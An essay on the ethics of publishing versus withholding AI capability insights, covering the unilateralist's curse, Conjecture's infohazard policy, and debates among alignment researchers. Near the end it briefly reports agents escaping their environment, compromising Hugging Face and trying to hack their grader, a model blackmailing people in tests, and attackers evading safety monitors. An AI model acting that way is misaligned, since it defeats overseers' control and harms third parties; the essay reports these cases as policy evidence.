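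Mckernon and Shovelain think it is much safer to work out what an AI values than what it is planning, because developers could feed knowledge of its plans back into the system to make it plan better. They also prefer tools that explain a model to people over tools that explain it to an AI, because the AI might use them to improve itself. They think very narrow studies, such as an analysis of how one small network learned clock-style arithmetic, are fairly safe.

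Avoiding a topic has a practical advantage over keeping findings secret, because researchers can't leak ideas they never had. The drawback is that others can continue the research without them. Companies have commercial reasons to study interpretability, and Mckernon and Shovelain concede that companies may do so less carefully and publicise the results more recklessly. They suspect that commercially minded researchers already vastly outnumber safety-minded ones, so that a few departures would change little. But if so, the departures would also do little to slow the research, and most of the benefit would have to come from whatever the researchers did instead.

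### Why a mistake in publishing is worse

A researcher who keeps an idea private can still publish it later, but can't take it back after publishing, because other people will have copied it or will remember how it works. When wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding look equally likely and equally bad, this is a reason to wait, since the researcher may learn more in the meantime.

However, the argument that publication is irreversible can apply too broadly. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that almost every comment on the internet is irreversible too, so anyone who makes this argument must also show that the harm could be large. Waiting is also partly irreversible, because if an idea would have helped alignment researchers this year, publishing it in three years doesn't give them back the time. And a result that nobody wants to hide may still go unpublished for lack of time, as Soares's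 work on tiling agents did.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five well-meaning researchers have separately found the same idea, and publishing it would do harm. If each has a 20% chance of deciding to publish, the probability that all five stay silent is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The idea is therefore published about two times out of three, even though each researcher was much more likely to keep it private.

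Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if it does harm. Each person estimates V with a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. If p is the chance that one person wrongly judges a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one of N people does so is

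P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which approaches certainty as N grows. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation, with errors that follow a bell curve), a person deciding alone would act about 16% of the time, but among four people somebody acts about half the time. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The trouble is that the most optimistic estimate settles the matter, and in a large group the most optimistic estimate is usually too high. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overrated the goods.

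One person's silence therefore protects an idea much less than it might seem to. If one of the five researchers decides never to publish, the chance that the idea stays private rises only from 33% to 41%. Even if four of them do, it rises only to 80%, because the fifth may still publish. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication would.

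They also describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could start an explosive chain reaction. He at first vowed to tell nobody, but assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments. When war broke out and a German bomb seemed likely, he told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project.

The figures for the five researchers depend on each of them judging independently. If they have read the same arguments and share the same blind spots, they will tend to publish or stay silent together, and the chance that the idea stays private is between 33% and 80%. The example also leaves out people who find the idea later, who make the secret harder to keep.

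### Group decisions and a rule of silence

The five would do much better if they voted. With the same 20% chance of error each, a majority would wrongly choose to publish only about 6% of the time, compared with 67% when any one of them can decide. But people have to know about the idea to vote on it, and whether to tell them is part of what the vote is supposed to decide. Bostrom and colleagues recognise this and suggest that someone who can't consult the others should imagine how they would vote and act on that. They also suggest publishing only if the idea looks clearly good, not just slightly better than nothing, and setting the bar higher the more people could publish it.

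Scientists have shown this kind of restraint before. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work.

The unilateralist's curse is a good reason to take the decision away from individuals, but it doesn't show that the group should always choose silence. The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block something good. In MIRI's closed sessions, participants could share nothing outside the session without everyone's active support. If five people work under that condition and each has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to an idea that would do good if published, the idea stays private 67% of the time, which is as bad as the original problem. The curse supports a standing rule of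 silence only if publishing most capability insights does more harm than good, and that depends on accepting something like Leake's argument.

A standing rule to keep capability insights private has the advantage that people can follow it without identifying the other holders of an idea or telling them anything. If the rule cut each person's chance of publishing from 20% to 2%, an idea known to five people would stay private about 90% of the time. The rule matters most for people who think publishing is harmless, but they are the least likely to follow it.

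Bostrom and colleagues also consider the objection that deferring to a group would have silenced people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. He would presumably have lost a vote on the leak among officials with access to the papers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks more readily than those who did damage, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects.

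### A legal ban on publishing

In *Why a research ban?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to publish new AI algorithms. They point out that a single 2017 paper, which introduced the transformer, started the development of large language models. They also argue, as Leake's post does not, that better algorithms could undermine a government's efforts to prevent superintelligence by controlling the specialised computers needed to train it. If it could be trained on ordinary consumer hardware, the controls would have to be far more intrusive and would fail sooner.

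Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking in private. They estimate that a ban would deter perhaps 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, and they would leave the rest to the police. They give no source for the figure, and even if it is right, 0.1% of 100,000 researchers is a hundred people. But those hundred would have to work without the funding academic research now receives, and they would risk prosecution if they formed a network to share results.

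A law at least binds people who disagree with it, unlike a forum norm. It would have to be international, because the unilateralist's curse also applies to countries. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if each government made its own rules, the country with the most favourable view of the research would be the most likely to allow it.

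## Deciding case by case, and the procedures written for it

Researchers who always withhold capability insights don't have to judge each idea, but they also hide ideas that would have done more good than harm. Those who decide case by case need a way to recognise dangerous ideas, and must then keep them private. Connor Leahy has faced such decisions as a student, a member of an open research community and the head of a company.

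### Leahy's copy of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to rebuild the full model and described the work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019). He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on it, and Google gave him free computing time. In early June he announced that he would release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

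Leahy also published an 11,000-word defence of his plan and asked readers to argue with it. Three OpenAI researchers talked to him for about an hour without changing his mind. Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI, then persuaded him that the precedent mattered more than GPT-2. Shlegeris argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns. Six days after publishing his defence, Leahy announced that he would not release the model, although he still believed most of what he had written.

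By then he had also learned that his copy was weak. In his *Addendum* (2019) he reported that it scored 43.8 on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, where lower is better, compared with 18.7 for OpenAI's model. He doubted his copy was even as dangerous as the small version OpenAI had already released, and called his decision mostly symbolic.

Leahy withheld a model rather than an idea. OpenAI had described GPT-2's design in a paper, and Leahy had already put his code and smaller models online. Two master's students with no experience of language modelling made and released their own copy of GPT-2 that summer, arguing in *OpenGPT-2* that withholding it made little sense when so many people could do the same. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019, as the last stage of a planned gradual release. By 2024 anyone could train a model of that class for about $20, according to Simon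 Willison's link-blog entry for *3rd June 2024*.

Leahy could ask for advice publicly because people already knew what he was thinking of releasing. A researcher with a secret idea can't do that without revealing it.

### What EleutherAI kept quiet

Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, a community of volunteers who built large language models and gave them away. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, described a group that did its research entirely in public, where anyone could watch and contribute at every stage. In a community like that, a volunteer who mentions an idea in a public chat channel has published it before anyone can discuss whether to. Leahy thought EleutherAI had been remarkably restrained for such an open group, but he saw obvious limits to what it could keep private.

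Leahy has said repeatedly that EleutherAI never had a policy of releasing everything. It released GPT-J, a smaller model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3, because he believed most of the damage from GPT-3 was done once OpenAI had published its paper and other labs knew what was possible. Safety researchers later used GPT-J to study how language models store facts. Leahy still accepted that releasing it might have been a mistake, and said EleutherAI would not have released a model that went beyond the state of the art.

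In an interview, Leahy said that EleutherAI had discovered at least two capability advances before anyone else and had kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. This often improves the answer, sometimes by a lot. He said that EleutherAI later published the idea, and he thought he had shown Yudkowsky an early draft. He did not say what the other advance was.

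This is one of the few withheld capability insights that outsiders can identify, and EleutherAI may not have had it to itself for long. According to Virtual Uncle's blog post *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google's Research Team Did*, anonymous users of the message board 4chan found the trick in July 2020. They were playing AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, and noticed that the model got better at mathematics and logic when its characters explained their steps. The trick spread to Twitter, Reddit and LessWrong over the next 18 months. Google researchers published the best-known paper on it in January 2022, 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, as Andy Matuschak points out in his note on *Chain-of-thought reasoning*.

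If the blog's account is right, EleutherAI kept quiet about an idea that strangers were already discussing in public, so its silence can't have delayed anyone much. EleutherAI was right that the idea was important, though, since today's reasoning models grew out of it.

EleutherAI also published experiments in which GPT-3 solved arithmetic problems it otherwise couldn't by breaking them into smaller ones. It presented the results as evidence for factored cognition, a proposal for answering hard questions by dividing them into easier ones. Some alignment researchers hoped this approach would make AI easier to supervise. This may be the publication Leahy meant. If so, research with an alignment purpose had again produced a way to improve a model's performance.

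### Conjecture's infohazard policy

Leahy founded Conjecture partly because he found it hard to get research done with volunteers. He expected the company to publish most of its interpretability work, but he wanted time to think before anything was released. He compared keeping ideas private at first to wearing a seatbelt. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligence, according to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*.

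Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on 29 July 2022. The policy applies to employees, interns and collaborators, and covers only information that could speed up the development of AGI, not information that would merely embarrass the company. It gives five examples of what to protect. Three are code that trains networks faster, a technique for doing so, and a theory that leads to such a technique. The other two concern techniques that are already in the published literature. Staff must not let outsiders know that Conjecture has used one of these to train networks faster, or that it is interested in doing so, because this would draw attention to the technique.

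Every project belongs to one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who may know | What it takes to open the project up |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | All members of the project and the infohazard coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | All members agree to make it public, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
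| Public | Anyone | Already open |

The infohazard coordinator, at first Leahy, knows every secret and private project, and chooses each project's tier together with its leader. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Conjecture also wanted staff to start any project as a secret if it could conceivably lead to capability progress. In practice, the company started from a position close to MIRI's and decided case by case when to open a project up.

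To share a secret with someone new, a member first asks the project's leader and then tells the other members, who can object. The coordinator settles disagreements and can veto a newcomer even if everyone else accepts them. Staff may say that they work on something secret, but nothing more. If somebody asks, they should admit that they are hiding things and explain why. They are supposed to pass on secrets by talking and avoid writing them down where possible.

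Making a public project secret again is much harder. Conjecture assumed that anything it had shared would stay public, and warned that a clumsy attempt to withdraw it would attract attention.

Conjecture kept secrets from most of its own staff because a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. Assuming people leak independently, if each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. It falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable and to 4% at 90%. Four people who are each 90% reliable would all keep a secret about 66% of the time, so telling fewer people helps more than modestly improving everyone's discretion.

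Conjecture's employees sign nondisclosure agreements, and the company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including executives. It treats honest mistakes more leniently so that people will report them quickly. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate and must be open about the verdict with everyone who knew the secret. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in the line of succession decides, and the company may bring in outside reviewers. The coordinator has a lot of power for one person, and hardly anyone outside the company could tell whether he used it well.

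Leahy also wanted employees to be able to ask for secrecy without losing standing. He had heard that safety staff at DeepMind wanted to withhold the Chinchilla paper but met resistance from colleagues who worked on capabilities. DeepMind published the paper, which showed how to get a better model from the same amount of computing.

Readers on LessWrong welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. One called it a process document because, apart from the five examples, it gave no help with deciding whether an idea was dangerous, or why. Conjecture's examples all concern faster training. None resembles chain-of-thought prompting, which makes a finished model more capable without further training, and which Leahy had treated as a secret worth keeping at EleutherAI.

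Conjecture planned to write better guidelines for assigning tiers after trying the policy for a few months. *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), another version of Conjecture's rules, replaces the names in the line of succession with job titles but keeps the same five examples.

Another reader noticed that a secret becomes harder to open up as more people learn it, since each new member gains a veto. A third worried that if the coordinator was busy with other projects, a team might wait weeks for permission to consult someone who could speed up its work. Someone else asked Conjecture to report in about six months on how the policy had worked, but recognised that the report might itself leak information.

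### Criteria for judging a result

Hobbhahn and Chan's 2023 post on publishing mechanistic interpretability research comes closer to providing criteria. They weigh how much a result helps alignment against how easily others could use it to advance capabilities. They say a result could improve models directly, although they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. It could also inspire someone else's improvement, as the induction-head study did, or become a tool that speeds up ordinary development, for instance by quickly showing engineers whether a model has learned a particular concept.

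They expect the most danger from foundational insights, because these can change how people design or train networks. They worry less about methods for detecting something inside a model, and see very little risk in a paper that adds one more example of a known kind of finding, such as another circuit. They also warn against taking comfort from a record of safe publication, because a few findings probably do most of the good and most of the harm. Someone who has safely published five minor results has learned little about what would happen with a major one.

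Hobbhahn and Chan treat publishing as a matter of degree. A researcher can send a document to a few trusted people, post it on a safety forum, put a preprint online or submit it to a conference, and each step reaches more readers who don't care about alignment. But a popular Twitter thread can bring a forum post to a much wider audience. They advise starting with a small circle if the work could significantly advance capabilities. They tell beginners not to worry much about their first project, and to ask someone more senior if they are worried.

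These criteria still require a lot of judgement. The induction-head study described a circuit, which might suggest low risk, but it also offered a general explanation of how language models pick up patterns from text, which is a foundational insight. An author who focused on the explanation would have shown the study only to trusted colleagues at first, and interpretability researchers elsewhere would have had to wait for one of their field's central results.

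Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion Hobbhahn and Chan included, prefers to ask more narrowly whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher without helping anyone understand models. He thinks that tracing indirect effects is too difficult and leaves people paralysed. His question is much easier to answer, but it would not have stopped publication of the induction-head study. Nanda and another contributor, Stephen Casper, both thought that research too dangerous to publish was often not worth doing. On that view, researchers have to decide at the start of a project, when they know least about what they will find.

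Hobbhahn and Chan could think of very few capability gains that had depended on interpretability. A more recent essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits sustained study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. It counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes interpretability's record look stronger. Even so, anyone applying the 2023 criteria today should probably expect a foundational result about attention to help capabilities researchers more than Hobbhahn and Chan expected.

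The kind of information matters too. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* expresses less concern about sharing facts about what AI agents can do than about sharing better ways of designing them. One reason it gives is the expectation that more investment in language models now will slow down progress later. It expresses hesitation about deliberately speeding up agents, even for the sake of safety.

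Barez and colleagues are mainly concerned about attackers. If a paper reveals which patterns a safety monitor checks for inside a model, someone can write inputs that avoid them. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to weigh the harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to help developers fix a deployed model's flaws before describing them in public. They don't think this risk justifies restricting interpretability research in general. Their advice works for a flaw because the researcher can publish once the developer has fixed it. A capability insight has no such fix, so a researcher who withholds one has no obvious time to release it.

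### Waiting for someone else to publish

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, avoids discussing some of his views on how AGI will work because he thinks they are either wrong or, if right, likely to bring AGI closer. Other alignment researchers have told him that his answers would help them make AI safer. In *"Endgame Safety" for AGI* (2023), he replied that they should work on something else until an AI researcher published the answer, which was "bound to happen sooner or later". In the meantime, he wrote, they could also plan for each possible answer.

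In the comments he gave a more general version. Suppose he knows X, a key ingredient of AGI, and another researcher needs X to work out an alignment idea, Y. If he keeps quiet, somebody will eventually publish X, and the other researcher can start on Y then. If a company such as DeepMind instead discovers X and keeps it secret, its own safety team can work out Y, and the company can take more time over safety because its competitors don't have X.

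Suppose AGI will arrive three years after X becomes public. If Byrnes publishes X today, alignment researchers have three years to work on Y. If he says nothing and someone else publishes X a year from now, researchers still have three years for Y, plus an extra year for alignment work that doesn't depend on X.

But this is true only if the lack of X is holding AGI back. If the obstacle is something else, such as the need for bigger data centres, AGI will arrive on the same date whatever Byrnes does, and his silence will leave two years for Y instead of three. He would need to know what is holding AGI back, and elsewhere in the same post he warns that it is very difficult to guess which obstacles will come up in what order.

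If others will find X anyway, keeping quiet can only delay it. If someone else would publish it next month, the delay is a month at most. Byrnes can't argue that little is lost by waiting because others will probably find X, and then count a long delay as the benefit.

The case where DeepMind discovers X is also less reassuring for everyone outside DeepMind, who can't work on Y and have to trust DeepMind to do it and to use its lead to slow down.

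One commenter argued that delay could also reduce the share of AI systems' effort that goes to safety. These systems may do much of the alignment research in the last years before AGI, and the labs that own them will decide how to use them. With three leading labs, one of them focused on safety, the share might be about a third. If a two-year delay let five less careful companies catch up, it might fall to an eighth. These figures are guesses, but the example shows that slower progress doesn't always leave safety researchers better placed.

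Byrnes could share his ideas privately, but he said that secrets can be "a giant awful mess" and that he might not want to burden others with them.

### Keeping ideas inside a company

In 2023, Anthropic said it "generally" did not publish capabilities research, which left room for exceptions. It is unclear whether the policy still holds. Anthropic's staff have still published on interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), for example, was written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, academia and safety nonprofits.

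A company that decides to withhold an idea then has to keep it from leaking. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways an outsider could get hold of such an idea. A company can lock away a finished model, which is a large file, on a few servers, but an idea exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The most valuable ideas are no easier to protect. Some are very short, and participants in the study thought one like the attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

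Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The first two are mostly good practice that many AI companies may already follow. At the third, a company formally classifies its information, separates its networks and looks for employees who might steal from it. At the top two levels, researchers may have to work in isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, undergo government-style vetting, and accept limits on their travel and on whom they talk to. Companies might need a government's help to do this. At every level above the first, companies have to divide their work more strictly so that fewer people know a whole idea.

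Conjecture's short access lists fit this advice, but Conjecture designed its policy to prevent accidents and dealt with spies in separate rules. The company's preference for talking over writing leaves hackers fewer documents to steal. However, the RAND study's experts thought that even weak adversaries could exploit human sources, and they considered careless conversation a major risk.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which ideas a company should protect, but they suggest considering how long an idea will stay valuable before someone else discovers it or a better one replaces it. Some ideas give their owner an advantage for years, but others last only a few weeks, and few companies would want to move their researchers into shielded buildings to protect those.

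## The case for publishing

Byrnes and Conjecture both assume that delaying AI progress is worthwhile and that researchers can slow it somewhat by keeping quiet. Most people who argue for publishing agree that delay has value, but they think a few worried researchers can cause very little of it by withholding their insights, and that doing so harms alignment research.

### The argument against individual withdrawal

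A LessWrong user called 307th made this argument in the October 2023 post *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*. "Timelines" is the forum's word for how soon advanced AI will arrive. 307th complained that slowing AI down had become an end in itself for alignment researchers, even when it got in the way of making AI go well.

307th sorts the ways of slowing AI by whom they affect. A government can impose a rule on everyone, or at least on a large group that includes people who don't care about the danger. Companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic can agree to pause capabilities work, but only companies that already worry about the risk would join. In the post, 307th argues against only the third way, individual withdrawal, in which one person turns down a job, drops a line of research or leaves a result unpublished.

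307th argues that as long as experts disagree about the danger, individual researchers who withdraw can only slow AI progress, not stop it, because everyone who disagrees with them will carry on. 307th doesn't estimate the size of the slowdown, and asks readers to guess the combined effect of all the unwritten papers and abandoned careers. This is a weak point in an argument about harms and benefits, since the conclusion depends on the slowdown being small.

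The post discusses the drawbacks in more detail. Anyone who works out how to align a general intelligence will have to know a good deal about how to build one, so promising alignment research will nearly always also help advance capabilities. A researcher who avoids all such research will avoid the work most likely to succeed. Soares made much the same observation in 2018 but concluded that researchers needed privacy to think about such ideas at all.

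In a post, 307th objects that MIRI's privacy also kept its ideas from other alignment researchers. 307th quotes someone involved in MIRI's research who thought the group had been "overly cautious with infosec" (information security). According to this person, MIRI feared that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there. They said MIRI did not have enough evidence to believe this and "should have shared more".

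Withholding alignment research also keeps it from the people who build the most capable systems. One commenter pointed out that once alignment is solved, every frontier lab still has to adopt the solution, and somebody has to make sure that nobody later builds an equally powerful system without it. The commenter doubted that a small group "carefully not talking to anyone else" could solve alignment, and was certain that it could not do the rest. This is a good reason to publish an alignment method, but not a faster way of training networks, which would make nobody safer if every lab adopted it.

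The remaining harms 307th describes come from people leaving the field. Labs that worry about risk employ many alignment researchers and give them computing power and the newest models, so if those labs shrank, there would be fewer such jobs and worse research. The public also listens to warnings from people who have built important AI systems. 307th mentions that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, put famous AI researchers, not Yudkowsky, at the top of the list of signatories to its 2023 statement on extinction risk. But a researcher who stays at a lab and doesn't publish one idea causes almost none of these harms, so they are a much stronger argument against Soares's request to stop advancing capabilities than against a decision not to publish.

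### Replies to 307th

Byrnes accepted that nearly all of these costs were real, but thought people had to weigh them case by case. He thought someone who joins OpenAI to argue for safety should keep checking what they are working on, whether they are actually arguing for safety, and whether colleagues are swaying them in ways they wouldn't endorse. He also thought the post had overlooked the option of waiting for someone else to publish an idea. He found his own decisions about publishing "super annoying and stressful" and never expected to learn whether they were right, but still preferred making them to following a blanket policy.

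307th answered that most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce the risk from AI. In 307th's view, frightened people readily believe that a paper might hasten disaster through a long chain of events, but dismiss an equally long chain by which it might help.

Byrnes said that if 307th thought faster progress did no harm, 307th should have said so in the post, because most of its argument would then be unnecessary. If faster progress does do harm, no one can know that the harm is too small to matter without looking at the particular case. Byrnes has the stronger argument. 307th's advice is as much a blanket rule as Leake's, and a researcher who followed it would have published even an idea that sped up AI a great deal and did nothing for safety.

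The argument about credibility was more evenly balanced. A commenter said that the public trusts people outside the labs more because their salaries don't depend on building AGI, citing the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio as examples. 307th replied that both had earned their standing by publishing the kind of AI research that researchers worried about AI risk now discourage, so fewer people like them would emerge in future. The commenter thought this effect would take decades to matter and expected AGI sooner. 307th disagreed, since OpenAI, founded in 2015, had brought AI risk to wide attention by 2022.

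Another commenter argued for avoiding experiments that also help capabilities, whether or not the best alignment work is theoretical. If it is theoretical and needs no large models, the field loses little. If it isn't, caution slows experimental alignment research but slows capabilities even more. The second claim is doubtful because, as a reader told Leake, such caution would probably slow alignment research much more than capabilities research.

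When a reader asked for a better strategy, 307th named OpenAI's approach as the most promising and said that alignment probably wouldn't be very hard if labs took proper precautions. Later events have cast doubt on that prediction. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. If alignment is harder than 307th expected, both sides have more at stake, because each month of delay matters more and so does each alignment idea that a researcher withholds.

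### Christiano's argument for sharing what models can do

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that evaluators should share their test tasks, their results, and descriptions of what models did well and badly. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the independent evaluator METR. He also favored sharing small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results, but he did not defend publishing better ways to train models.

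The team was more cautious about publishing than Christiano was. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that summer, it left out transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. Christiano hoped it would eventually share much more.

Much of Christiano's argument concerns language-model agents, programs that use a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. The best-known in 2023 was AutoGPT, which took a goal from a user and repeatedly prompted a language model for the next step. Christiano thought this was an unusually safe way to build a powerful system because the agent chose steps that a person would rate highly given the goal, and people could read those steps. The agent did not need to maximise a numerical score, so it was less likely to exploit loopholes in one. A good agent design could also do the same work with a weaker model, which he thought was less likely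 to learn to deceive the people training it.

He also worried about what he called "dry tinder". Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, many easy improvements would be left unmade, and someone could later use them to make AI much more capable very quickly and cheaply. Spending more on agents early would get those improvements made while models were still weak.

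Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later, when progress would be slower than it would otherwise have been. He also guessed that a day for safety research is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can then study the systems that actually worry them. On those numbers the trade breaks even:

1 day lost now × 1 = ½ day gained later × 2

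He thought the repayment could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days. At 0 the trade is a loss, and at 0.9 it is a net gain worth 0.8 of a present day. He thought late time was worth even more for policy. He therefore called faster progress on agents neutral or perhaps good, though he hesitated to speed it up on purpose.

Christiano saw a larger benefit in sharing test results, because people would better understand what they were dealing with. A company that underestimates its model may protect it poorly against theft, or assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments mostly respond to what AI can visibly do. He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent, and made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

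Christiano thought that downside was small because the people pushing AI forward hardest already had a good feel for what their models could do, so published results would mostly inform outsiders. Leake assumes instead that a public idea mostly helps people who build stronger systems. Both can be right, because Leake is mainly worried about ideas for making AI and Christiano is writing about measurements of it. A lab can use a new training method immediately, but a test score may only confirm what its engineers had already noticed.

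Christiano also considered whether evaluators might be making the unilateralist's mistake. He believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing this information, and said he would become more sceptical if he learned that a majority in some relevant community opposed it.

### How his expectations have fared

Christiano was right that governments would respond to capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials determined that it had capabilities like those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Officials can only respond to a model's capabilities in this way if somebody tests the model and tells them the results.

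Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a view similar to Christiano's about early and late time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He compared studying the alignment of those models to doing experiments on bacteria to understand human psychology, and called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Anthropic was building models throughout those years, so he has a motive to think that early speed did little harm.

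Christiano's hopes for agents look worse. He wrote that agents could probably become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, where a system gets a good score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped its intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader judging them. He adds that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

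This doesn't settle the order of events, because agents were already doing much useful work by then. But Christiano had also expected even the models of 2023 to avoid plans that people would find unacceptable, and the much stronger agents of 2026 did not. Part of the explanation may be that the 2026 agents differed from those he had in mind, since a grader provides the kind of measurable goal that he thought AutoGPT could do without.

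There is no sign yet of the later slowdown that was supposed to offset early progress. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with this help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Progress might have been even faster if companies had neglected agents until now, but nobody can test this. The lack of a slowdown weakens the case for improving agents more than the case for sharing test results, which depends much less on agents being safe.

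### Infohazard claims as cover for hoarding

When a researcher withholds a result as an infohazard, outsiders can't examine it to judge whether the label is justified. A company can use the same label when it has other reasons to withhold research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in the alignment training programme MATS, uses the term "safety hoarding" for a lab keeping important safety research to itself for commercial gain.

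The essay suggests several motives for withholding research. A lab might want customers to see it as the only safe one, or expect a lead over its rivals when the law becomes stricter. It might have found a safety method that costs too much to use, and fear criticism for not using it. It might not want to describe a danger that it can't yet fix. Safety research that also improves capabilities is the hardest case, because a lab can truthfully say that publication would be dangerous while using the improvement in its own products.

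The essay's evidence comes mostly from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety but that most of the work "isn't published". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company did publish most of its research relevant to extinction risk, but warned that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

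Former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become especially wary of papers that might make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. Two Anthropic researchers described their company more favourably to the essay's author. One said in 2023 that its policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that staff were generally free to publish but had to weigh the effort.

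These accounts show that labs leave some safety research unpublished, sometimes out of concern for their reputation. None describes a lab calling something an infohazard to hide a commercial motive. The author is confident only that labs keep some safety research internal, and thinks most of it probably stays internal for lack of time or because the results are minor. One reader added that much of the labs' safety research is about supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check. Because that work is also useful for capabilities, the reader said, labs may have an honest reason to withhold it.

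The essay's clearest example of hoarding comes from self-driving cars. In an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, people in the industry explained why their companies were reluctant to share crash data. They regarded safety knowledge as private and a competitive advantage, and one called data "the new gold". A self-driving car company has to show that its cars are safe before it can put them on the road, and buyers worry about crashes. But a commenter on the essay doubted that customers would pay an AI company extra to lower the risk of human extinction, since everyone else on Earth would share the benefit. If so, labs have less commercial reason to hoard research on catastrophic risks than research on everyday reliability.

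Reputation may matter more. Another commenter recalled the hostile news coverage after Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, and thought the press had punished the one company that published such research. The coverage gave any lab that saw it a new reason to keep quiet about similar findings, whether or not they were dangerous to share.

The essay proposes that outside auditors, bound by confidentiality, review a lab's unpublished safety research. They could tell unsafe results from embarrassing ones without making either public. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices. Amodei wants such evaluators to check that companies keep their safety commitments and to report incidents, but his description of their work doesn't include reviewing decisions not to publish.

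### Restraint that binds everyone

Someone can oppose individual withdrawal and still support slowing AI development. 307th left open whether governments should slow AI down, and MIRI itself has turned from private research to campaigning for an international halt. When one researcher stays silent, others can carry on, a problem that a rule for everyone avoids.

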